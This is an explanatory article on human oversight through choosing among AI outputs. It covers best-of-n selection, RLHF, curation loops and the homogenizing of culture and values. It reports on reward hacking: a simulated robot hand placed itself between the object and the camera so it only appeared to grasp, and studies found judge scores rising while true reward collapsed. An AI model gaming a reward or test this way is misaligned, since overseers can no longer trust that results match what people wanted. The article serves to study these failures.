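# Human oversight by choosing among AI outputs: effects on culture, values and control

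## How human feedback becomes a choice among candidates

Choosing among AI outputs is a form of human oversight in which an AI model produces several versions of a piece of work, such as a picture, an answer, a plan or a piece of software, and a person keeps the one they like best. Researchers first used such choices to train AI systems, and companies have since built them into products for the public. Critics expect this form of oversight to make culture, and perhaps people's values, more uniform, while defenders see it as a practical way for people to stay in charge of machines that do most of the work.

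A user of the image generator Midjourney types a request, gets back a grid of four pictures, and picks one to "upscale", or render at a higher resolution. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, use the example request "butterfly going to the bathroom". In their example, only the picture the user upscales goes into JourneyDB, a public dataset.

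Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the *JourneyDB* dataset by downloading the chat history of a public channel on the messaging platform Discord, where Midjourney users typed their requests and picked among the results. They collected 4,692,751 pictures from about 1.7 million distinct requests. They wanted to train and test models that interpret generated pictures, not to train a new image generator. But a generator trained on such a collection would learn from what users liked rather than from what the old generator usually made. Users who only wanted a larger picture of a butterfly would then have helped decide what a later model learns.

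Upscaling a picture is an imperfect sign that the user likes it. According to Midjourney's *Upscalers*, the buttons marked U1 to U4 once enlarged a picture and used some of the subscriber's computing time. Since version 5, they only separate the selected picture from the grid and use none of that time, so a click is probably weaker evidence of preference than it was. The AI researcher Jim Fan guessed in April 2023 that Midjourney was training on these clicks, since it would be "a huge waste" not to. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, states that image companies do use these selections to adjust their models.

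### From making to approving

Choosing is near one end of the range of ways a person can work with an AI model. The example of a short story shows the steps in this range, from the most human input to the least.

| Human act | What the person does | What the AI model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Writes the story | Little or nothing |
| Planning | Settles the characters and the plot | The text |
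| Editing | Rewrites parts of a draft | The draft |
| Commenting | Explains what is wrong with a draft | The draft and the revisions |
| Choosing | Picks one of several finished stories | Every version |
| Approving | Accepts or refuses one finished story | The only version |

Real uses mix these acts. The Midjourney user plans a little by typing a request, then chooses. Approving is close to choosing, since the user has one option and can refuse it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way for risky steps. Its documentation describes an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask the user before acting.

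The generator is the AI model that produces the versions, and the chooser is the person who picks among them. The candidate set is the set of versions shown for one request, and n is the number of candidates in it. In the Midjourney case, n is 4.

### Where people already choose

By late 2026, the user's main task in several widely available products is to choose among outputs, at least when the product asks for a decision. Image grids are the most familiar example, and chatbots sometimes show paired answers. In *Feedback*, Google tells users of AI Studio, its site for working with its AI models, that they may occasionally see two responses side by side and be asked which they prefer. Google records the preferred response along with the other options shown, and uses the feedback to develop its products and machine learning. This record is fuller than JourneyDB, which keeps the chosen output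 but not the alternatives.

OpenAI has asked ChatGPT users the same kind of question, telling them that their choice will help improve the product. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains of getting two answers that were practically identical except for a capital letter and, at other times, two answers that were both wrong. Lambert shows a pair from his own use of ChatGPT that was nearly as similar, and treats it as a sign of how noisy this kind of data can be. Arena, a public site where people compare models, lets them declare a tie.

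Programmers can now choose among whole attempts at a task. OpenAI added this option to Codex in June 2025. In its announcement, which a forum member quotes in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI invited users to "pick the best approach" from several responses to one task. The code editor Cursor has a command, /best-of-n, that gives one task to several models at once. According to Cursor's *Worktrees* documentation, each model works in its own copy of the project, and nothing enters the main copy until the user picks a winner and applies it. Some programmers doubt that this is worth the trouble. In *What's the point of multiple agents?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user replied to an explanation of the feature, "I also don't see the value."

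An AI agent can also make the choice itself. The software company Coder describes an agent that waits for its own parallel runs to finish and then "synthesizes the strongest result". The user then approves a result instead of choosing among candidates, which corresponds to the next row down in the table.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one judged best. The judge may be a person or a program. In Lambert's example, a program scores four answers to one request at 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and best-of-n keeps the first. Selection alone does not change the model, but training it on the selected outputs does. If developers repeat this training, with people choosing among the outputs of each new model, the result is a curation loop.

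The scores in that example are rewards, numbers for how much a chooser likes an output. Developers can't measure rewards directly, so they infer them from people's picks, usually by assuming that people pick the candidate with the higher reward more reliably when the gap is larger. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, a candidate whose reward is one point higher wins about 73 percent of the time. Ferbach and colleagues extend this model to larger candidate sets. A reward model is a program trained on many of people's picks to predict the reward of outputs no person has seen.

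OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early demonstration in which a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program fitted a reward function to these picks, and the robot practiced to score well on it. The program then showed the person more pairs, concentrating on those where its predictions were least certain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 picks, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and some 70 hours of simulated practice. A scoring rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the technical paper on this method, adds that in some domains people found it easier to compare clips than to score them numerically,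 and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

The same researchers tried to train a robot to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The training worked as designed. The person kept picking the clip that looked right, so their choices did not give them reliable control over what the robot learned. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped the person judge depth.

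OpenAI later applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes four steps: train a first model to write summaries, have people compare pairs of summaries, train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and then train the first model further so that its summaries earn a high reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert attributes its success partly to the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. He also points out that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown. The model can learn from a comparison even if every candidate is wrong.

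Developers need some way to say how far such training has moved a model. The usual measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, the formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. Suppose a generator draws cats in four styles, each a quarter of the time. After training on people's picks, it uses one style 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then about 0.45 nats, or 0.64 bits. Had nothing changed, it would be zero. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty proportional to this number from the reward, which discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started.

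KL divergence measures how much the generator's output distribution changes, not whether it narrows. If the generator in the example had started with the lopsided probabilities and training had evened them out, the divergence would be about 0.43 nats, almost the same as for the original change in the opposite direction.

Collective diversity is how much the works of many people differ from one another. Researchers usually measure it by converting each text or picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar works close together, and averaging the distances between pairs. If three people each write a story, one about a lighthouse keeper, one about a court case and one about a dog in space, the distances might be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. If each person instead asks a generator for four stories and picks a favorite, all three might choose one about a lighthouse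 keeper, and the distances might fall to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. Each person may have a better story than before, chosen from four quite different ones, so the loss of diversity is visible only when the three choices are compared.

### What choosing leaves to people

The study of cultural evolution offers a more general way to describe what a chooser keeps and gives up. Researchers in this field hold that culture changes in a similar way to species, through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that a population has different cultural traits, such as different tunes or ways of building a house. Transmission means that people acquire traits from one another, for example by observation or teaching. Selection means that some traits become more common because more people adopt them. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of all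 three from Europe between 1300 and 1600, when Chinese gunpowder added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and a new enthusiasm for classical art changed selection.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines now take part in the selection, transmission and variation of ideas all at once. Recommendation systems influence selection by determining what people see. Chatbots pass on knowledge that people once got from teachers and books. Image generators add variation by recombining existing ideas, as in a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, although they may be unable to go beyond the concepts in their human-made training data. Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest that in RLHF the machine is like a student who produces an array of solutions, and people are like teachers who select the most suitable.

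In these terms, people who choose among candidates do the selection, and the generator produces most of the variation. Whether that is a loss depends partly on what people do next. Go gives some reason for optimism. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, in part with a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. Professional play, as measured by a strong Go program, had hardly improved since 1950, but it improved suddenly after the match. Brinkmann and colleagues report that players did not just imitate AlphaGo but began to find moves unlike both its moves and the old human ones. The example may not carry over, because Go players still had to play their own games, while a person who only picks from a grid gets less practice at producing anything. Brinkmann and colleagues list it as an open conjecture whether creative machines will help people take part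 in creative exploration or crowd them out.

Users' choices can also influence which candidates are generated later. Midjourney's *Personalization* describes how users rank pairs of pictures and the generator then adapts its results to their preferences, with a setting for how strongly it does so. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* puts the minimum at 40 ratings and says that a profile should be fairly stable by 200. Users can upload their own pictures to steer the model, so they contribute more than choices. They can also enter a short code to use someone else's profile, so that person's taste shapes the candidates they see.

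*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) extends this argument by describing generative AI as a new "coordinating substrate", roughly a shared medium through which people's ideas become more aligned. It also warns that the models researchers use to measure culture now influence it, so better measurements of a culture's current state may come with worse forecasts of its future. This claim is theoretical, but if it is right, it should lower confidence equally in forecasts that culture will narrow and in forecasts that nothing will be lost.

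The popular view in the technology industry is that selection was always the valuable part of creative work. Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, quotes the investor Paul Graham, who expects taste to become "even more important" when anyone can make anything, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who calls it "a new core skill". Their model is the music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and is paid for his confidence in his taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that such talk reflects anxiety among industry leaders who are deskilling their own workers, and that language models already contain human judgments of taste, including ratings of their answers. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, objects that Rubin chose among exceptional musicians, whereas someone who picks from a language model's output is choosing among averages. On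 this account, taste comes from doing the work, and a person who stops doing it ends up only filtering a machine's output. The objection depends on the premise that generators produce averages, which researchers can test.

### Narrowing and control

Narrowing means that people's works or values become more alike over time. A fall in quality is not narrowing, and neither is a change of fashion that leaves people as different from each other as before. Either works or values can narrow without the other, since people may write increasingly similar stories and still disagree about politics and religion. People copied one another long before AI, so the fair comparison is with what they would have made or believed without it.

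Beyond picking a favorite, control requires that outcomes match what people want, that people can get something that wasn't offered, and that they can reverse course. The robot hand in front of the camera fails the first condition, because the person's picks took effect but the result was not what the person wanted. The ChatGPT user with two wrong answers can't easily get a right one, at least within the vote itself, so it matters a great deal there who decides the options. Cursor does well on the third condition, because the main copy of the project stays untouched until the user applies a result.

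A narrower range of results does not always mean that people have lost control. If everyone in a town wants a white house and chooses one from a catalog that also offers blue, the streets become more uniform, but the residents get what they asked for. If the builder assigned colors at random, the streets would be more varied, but the residents would have no control over the color of their houses.

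## How much one choice among n candidates can change

Picking the best of a few candidates can improve a result a lot, but the pick is usually something the generator might well have produced anyway. Both effects can be calculated for best-of-n, which keeps the output with the highest reward. The simplest calculations assume that the generator draws each output independently, the judge is always right and no two outputs tie.

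### How often the pick wins

The usual measure of improvement is the win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats a fresh draw from the same generator. Suppose a user picks the best of four pictures and the generator then makes a fifth. All five come from the same generator, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the user's pick beats the fifth picture four times in five. In general, the win rate with n candidates is n/(n+1), compared with one half when there is no selection.

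Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate of the best of n candidates against a fresh draw is at most n/(n+1). Ties count as half a win and lower the rate. In their example, a generator returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a judge prefers 1. However large n is, a fresh draw will also be a 1 half the time, so the win rate can't rise above 75 percent.

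### How far the pick moves the output

To calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from a single draw, rank all possible outputs from worst to best and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The best of n therefore has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

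D = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

Many papers quoted this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the generator never produces the same output twice, but real generators do, and a duplicate adds nothing to the choice. In the example with 0 and 1, selection can at most turn a coin flip into a certainty, a change of one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when even the most likely output has a probability far below 1/n², as is common with long texts. It is much too high for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where nearly every draw gives the same answer.

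| n | Win rate against one draw | KL divergence, at most | Share of outputs left by a cutoff with the same KL | Chance that a 1-in-100 output is in the candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 bits | 82% | 2% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.92 bits | 53% | 4% |
| 16 | 94% | 2.65 bits | 16% | 15% |
| 64 | 98% | 4.58 bits | 4% | 47% |

The cutoff column illustrates what the bits mean. Discarding the worse half of all possible outputs and drawing at random from the rest moves the distribution by exactly one bit, and each further halving adds another. Choosing the best of four moves it by slightly less than one bit, and choosing the best of 64 moves it about as much as keeping only the top 4 percent.

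For the same KL divergence, best-of-n improves the win rate more than a cutoff does. The best of four beats a fresh draw 80 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for a random draw from the top 53 percent. The best possible method for a given KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with this method on small examples and found almost the same results when they measured win rate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example that measures reward instead, in which ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off until n is about 50. A softer rule, which usually but not always picks the top output, comes closer.

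With that qualification, a person who picks from a grid gets nearly the largest improvement possible for such a small change. Because the change is small, a single choice does little to make culture more uniform, but it also gives people little control over the result.

### Choosing compared with instructing

A written instruction can carry far more information than a choice. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated that printed English carries about one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to measure about 3.7 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one, across 925 Reddit stories. At three to four characters per token, that is also roughly one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner,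 Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives estimates that are within Shannon's bounds after 100 characters of text and keep falling as the text gets longer. A short request has little earlier text to make it predictable, so one bit per character is probably too low an estimate for it.

Even at that rate, the 31 characters of "butterfly going to the bathroom" carry about 31 bits, roughly 34 times as much as the later choice among four pictures. To change the output as much by choosing alone, the user would have to pick the best of nearly six billion pictures. The butterfly request is not unusually long. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with AI assistants, the median user message is 13 tokens, or about 48 bits at the rate Zhong and colleagues found. People also write more for some tasks than for others. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of conversations with AI models that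 can search the web, requests to look up a fact averaged 16 words and requests to process a text averaged 85.

Not every bit in an instruction shapes the output, because two different wordings can lead to the same picture. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a person's input does shape a text. They calculate the text's surprisal, which is higher the less probable the text is under a language model, both without the person's input and with it. If the input lowers the surprisal from 100 nats to 40, it accounts for 60 percent of the text. This share was highest when the person supplied a full draft for the model to polish, and it fell step by step when they supplied only a summary, a title or a subject. People who judged which of two texts had the larger human contribution agreed with the measure about 96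 percent of the time, although the pairs left out close cases.

A choice among four replies looks tiny next to the information in the reply itself. Replies in *ThoughtTrace* are around 561 tokens long. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) reports that fluent model-written prose carries about one nat per token, so such a reply holds roughly 800 bits. Picking the best of four replies accounts for about a tenth of one percent of that.

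But Amin and colleagues also show why such percentages should not be read as a measure of human contribution. They added eight random codes to requests that had given a language model only the title of a news article, and asked the model to copy the codes into its text. The average score rose from 55 to 75 percent, although the codes added nothing to the articles. Bits measure how much an input narrows down the output, whether or not the details matter to anyone. Likewise, a user who picks a software plan that keeps the customer database over an equally likely one that deletes it supplies at most one bit, even though that choice may be the most important in the project.

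### What the generator rarely offers

A user can choose only from the candidates in the set. If a kind of output appears in 1 percent of draws, the chance that a set of n contains at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is about 4 percent at n = 4, 15 percent at n = 16 and 47 percent at n = 64. A user who wanted only this kind of output would need 69 candidates for an even chance of seeing one, and 299 for a 95 percent chance.

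The same arithmetic limits how much users can change the results by choosing. Even if every user picked the rare kind whenever it appeared, a grid of four would raise its share from 1 percent of results to just under 4 percent. In general, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was, a fact that Sriraman and Block (2026) use in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. It therefore can't yield an output that the generator never produces.

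The odds are worse for exceptional work. A generator that imitated human Go players perfectly would include AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move in about one of every 2,500 sets of four candidates. Beirami and colleagues work through a similar case, in which the generator has five possible outputs and the best has a probability of one in 10,000. As n grows, selection soon settles on the best of the four common outputs, and raising n further changes almost nothing until n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear.

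A chooser who sees only the common outputs cannot know that a better one exists. Someone who can describe the missing output can ask for it instead.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Every judge sometimes gives a high reward to a poor output, and each extra candidate is another chance for such an output to be chosen. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

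Suppose a reward model is reliable except among the outputs it ranks in the top 5 percent, where it gives the worst work its highest scores. The highest-scoring of four outputs comes from that range 19 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for 16 outputs and 96 percent for 64. Khalaf and colleagues built cases of this kind from 60,000 answers to a single request. As n grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then collapsed. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

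Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published early scaling results on the problem in 2023. Khalaf and colleagues follow their method of treating one fixed reward model as the truth and training other reward models on its preferences. This gives them the "true" reward of thousands of outputs without asking people about each one. They trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and had them pick among as many as 12,600 answers to each request. In some cases the true reward rose and then fell as n grew, so they could find the best n and stop there. When it fell from the start, the best policy was not to select at all.

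Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain mathematically why more candidates can hurt. They assume that the judge's squared error is small on average across the generator's ordinary outputs. They then compare the average true reward of best-of-n with that of some better model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short by at most

C/n + ε·√n.

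Here C is larger when the generator rarely produces the kind of output the better model would, and ε is the judge's typical error. Going from 4 candidates to 64 divides C/n by 16, because good outputs are more likely to appear, but it multiplies ε·√n by 4. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with √n in some cases, so the bound is not just pessimistic.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the effect of selection depended heavily on the reward model. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered elementary school math problems, and a reward model picked the best of 8,192 answers. With the smallest of four reward models, accuracy was 5.6 percent lower than without selection. With the largest, it was 13.1 percent higher. Huang and colleagues also tested a method that limits how strongly selection can favor answers the language model rarely produces. This method turned the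 loss with the smallest reward model into a 0.9 percent gain and kept most of the gain with the largest, at 12.4 percent.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true reward of the chosen output can change direction at most once as n increases, assuming that an output's average true reward depends only on where the judge ranks it. The average for the chosen output may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is too strong, since a sufficiently good judge can produce a steady rise. Their method for finding the peak needs a sample of true rewards, which may be hard to get when the question is what people really want.

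Sriraman and Block are more favorable to ordinary best-of-n. They assume that the judge seldom misorders two ordinary outputs, and they measure success by win rate instead of average reward. Under these assumptions, no selection method can guarantee much better results than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that picks at random from a fixed top share of the candidates. With 64 candidates and a share of one quarter, it would pick one of the top 16. Its win rate by the judge's own scores is about 87 percent, compared with 98 percent for ordinary best-of-n. But drawing more candidates no longer makes the judge's errors more harmful, because selection can't make any output more than four times as likely as it would otherwise be. Sriraman and Block still expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this protection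 isn't needed, because the variant requires someone to set the share.

The two papers differ mainly in what they count as success. Win rate counts a disastrous pick as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one, while under average reward it can outweigh hundreds of good picks. Win rate is a reasonable measure for choosing from a grid of butterfly pictures. Average reward is safer for choosing among software plans, any of which might delete a database, and the warning from Huang and colleagues matters more there.

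More recent work confirms that the judge's score alone can't show when to stop increasing n. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers per problem from each of three language models on 1,319 math problems. The reward model's average score rose with n, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They propose choosing n from past results and going back to a single draw unless there is good statistical evidence that selection helps. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reduces reward hacking by combining several reward models and adjusting their weights.

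Choosing among four outputs is relatively safe because, with so few candidates, a person's errors of judgment have a limited effect. If 1 percent of a generator's outputs look right but are wrong, at most 4 percent of the user's picks will be of that kind, even if the user falls for every one. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object resulted from much stronger optimization, in which the robot practiced at length against a program trained on the person's picks.

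### From one choice to a new model

Distillation extends the effect of choosing beyond a single result. Developers collect many requests, the generator produces n outputs for each, a judge keeps the best one, and the developers train the model on the winners. If the training works perfectly, one output from the new model is as good as the best of n from the old one. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained its language model Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs in this way, and that several later papers develop methods for this kind of distillation.

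People who share the judge's taste benefit both from the distilled model and from choosing among its outputs. After perfect distillation with n = 4, picking the best of four outputs from the new model is equivalent to picking the best of 16 from the old one. Their win rate against the original generator rises from 80 to 94 percent, while they still look at only four candidates.

The result can be much worse for people whose tastes differ from the judge's. Suppose a quarter of a generator's pictures are in a style that the judge always ranks last. The judge picks that style from four candidates only when all four are in it, which happens one time in 256. Perfect distillation therefore cuts the style from 25 percent of outputs to 0.4 percent. Someone who likes the style would then find it in fewer than 2 percent of grids of four, down from 68 percent.

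The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is still at most 0.92 bits. It hardly reflects the loss because it averages over the new model's outputs, which almost never include the missing style. Best-of-four can at most quadruple an output's probability, but it can reduce that probability by a much larger factor. The example is extreme because it assumes that the judge never prefers the unpopular style. If many people with different tastes chose the winners, more of that style would survive. With the same judge, a second round of perfect distillation would cut it further, to about one output in four billion.

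## Why the candidates resemble one another

The win rate of best-of-n doesn't measure how much the candidates differ, so it is the same even when all n are small variations on one idea. A user who gets four similar pictures can pick the best one but has little control over what kind of picture it is.

Candidates resemble one another because they all come from the same probability distribution. If that distribution heavily favors one answer, even independent draws will mostly repeat it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), such models can describe the right spread of answers in a single reply, yet they settle on one answer when a user asks for a random draw. The problem grows at every stage of the training that turns a text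 predictor into an assistant. The model therefore often contains alternatives that seldom reach the candidate set.

A user who sends the same request to several companies' models may get less variety than they hoped for, because even separately trained models converge. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on AI models' legal judgments, gives three reasons for this: the models have similar designs, learn by the same method of predicting the next token, and go through overlapping kinds of fine-tuning.

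### The Artificial Hivemind study and its critics

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 26,070 open-ended requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations and selected 100, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They had 25 leading models answer each of the 100 requests 50 times. They then converted the answers into embeddings and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

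In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the study's most famous example, the metaphors for time seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

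Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a method of sampling words that its inventors say increases variety. About 61 percent of output pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and the researchers concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed three parts of this account in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using data that the original researchers had shared. They first examined the two clusters by having a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90 percent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. Fifteen newer models gave the river 80.5 percent of the time, but also gave many rarer images, such as a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was also one of the least varied of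 the 12 topics they tested. A revised version of the original paper more cautiously describes "two visually prominent regions" in a plot.

A person choosing among AI outputs is worse off when one idea dominates them than when two do. Of the newer models' answers built on a single metaphor, 85 percent used the river, so four such answers drawn at random would all use it about 52 percent of the time.

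The second dispute concerns the baseline, which was pairs of answers to unrelated requests. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often. Much, but not all, of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

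Their last objection is to the conclusion about training. They found no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so we can learn little about other remedies from its failure. Rewording the request did help, for example by telling the models, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers whose idea the labeling model could identify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

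After this criticism, the evidence still supports a concentration on a favorite idea and some excess similarity, but not the claims about two clusters and the need for retraining. The newer models in the reassessment still gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.805 among each model's own answers. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to give less diverse answers to the Hivemind requests (a correlation of −0.59).

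Neither side measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that make the comparison may be imitating them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but discarded it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to one model from each of seven companies. When the task was to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork, the average distance between two people's answers was 0.738, compared with 0.459 between two models'. The gap was smaller when they counted only one-word uses, which leave little room for a shared writing style, at 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. In a related test with more objects, five models from Meta's Llama family differed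 from one another about as much as the seven companies' models did (0.441 compared with 0.445).

### Better on average, less varied together

Similar candidates are not necessarily bad. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 product ideas that business students proposed in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. The products had to appeal to college students and cost no more than $50. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each one.

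Average purchase intent was 40 percent for the students' ideas and 46 percent for GPT-4's, or 49 percent when the request included examples of successful ideas. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, the ratings hardly changed, so more persuasive wording does not explain the difference. Other raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel, at 36 to 37 percent compared with 41 percent for the students' ideas.

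The student and GPT-4 sets differed much more than the individual ideas did. The average similarity was 0.22 between two student ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 between two GPT-4 ideas. At least 80 percent of that gap remained after a language model rephrased all the ideas, so it came mostly from their content. Terwiesch and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in data from three earlier studies.

The students' ideas covered a wider range, but the farther a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the fewer people wanted to buy the product. GPT-4 and the students produced the same number of ideas that were above the median in both novelty and purchase intent. Someone who needs one good product would do better to choose from GPT-4's list. The narrow range of GPT-4's ideas matters more to a company that wants a varied portfolio, or to a market in which many companies choose from similar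 lists. The comparison used one class of students and a model from March 2023, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models.

### When the preferred answer is missing

Purchase intent is averaged over buyers, but an average answer may not suit people who disagree about values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether models offer the range of values that people want. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

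The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and picked one of four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers had prepared three of the replies, one at each end of one of the two dimensions and a balanced one in between. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the main analysis left out picks of that reply. A secular-rational or self-expression pick counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. In every country, people's average scores centered on the balanced midpoint, but many people leaned clearly to one side on each dimension.

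Next, 21 models answered the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o judged which values each reply favored. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's scores. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values. The 41 percent figure is rough because each person's two scores were based on only about 14 picks, so some of the spread among people is chance.

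The finding about candidate sets does not depend on that figure. Averaged across models, a set of four replies from the same model included at least one traditional reply only 15 percent of the time and at least one survival reply 30 percent of the time. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help.

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. She would like a reply that draws on her faith, but all four candidates are secular. The table gives invented rewards for five possible replies. Suppose also that Ana picks according to the Bradley–Terry model extended to four candidates, in which the chance of picking a reply is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward.

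| Reply | Ana's reward | Chance of a pick, secular set | Chance of a pick, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: healing takes time | 1.0 | 28% | 10% |
| B: be patient with yourself | 0.9 | 25% | 9% |
| C: grief has no timetable | 0.9 | 25% | 9% |
| D: let yourself rest | 0.8 | 23% | Not in the set |
| E: may your faith give you strength | 3.0 | Not in the set | 72% |

Ana picks A, but her choice is close to random, and she would probably have picked the religious reply if she had seen it. The record shows that she preferred A to B, C and D, so a reader might conclude that she especially likes to hear that healing takes time, or that she prefers secular comfort.

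The record can't show her disappointment either, because the chance of picking each reply depends only on the differences between rewards. A delighted user who gave the four secular replies rewards of 5.0, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8 would have the same chance of picking each one as she does.

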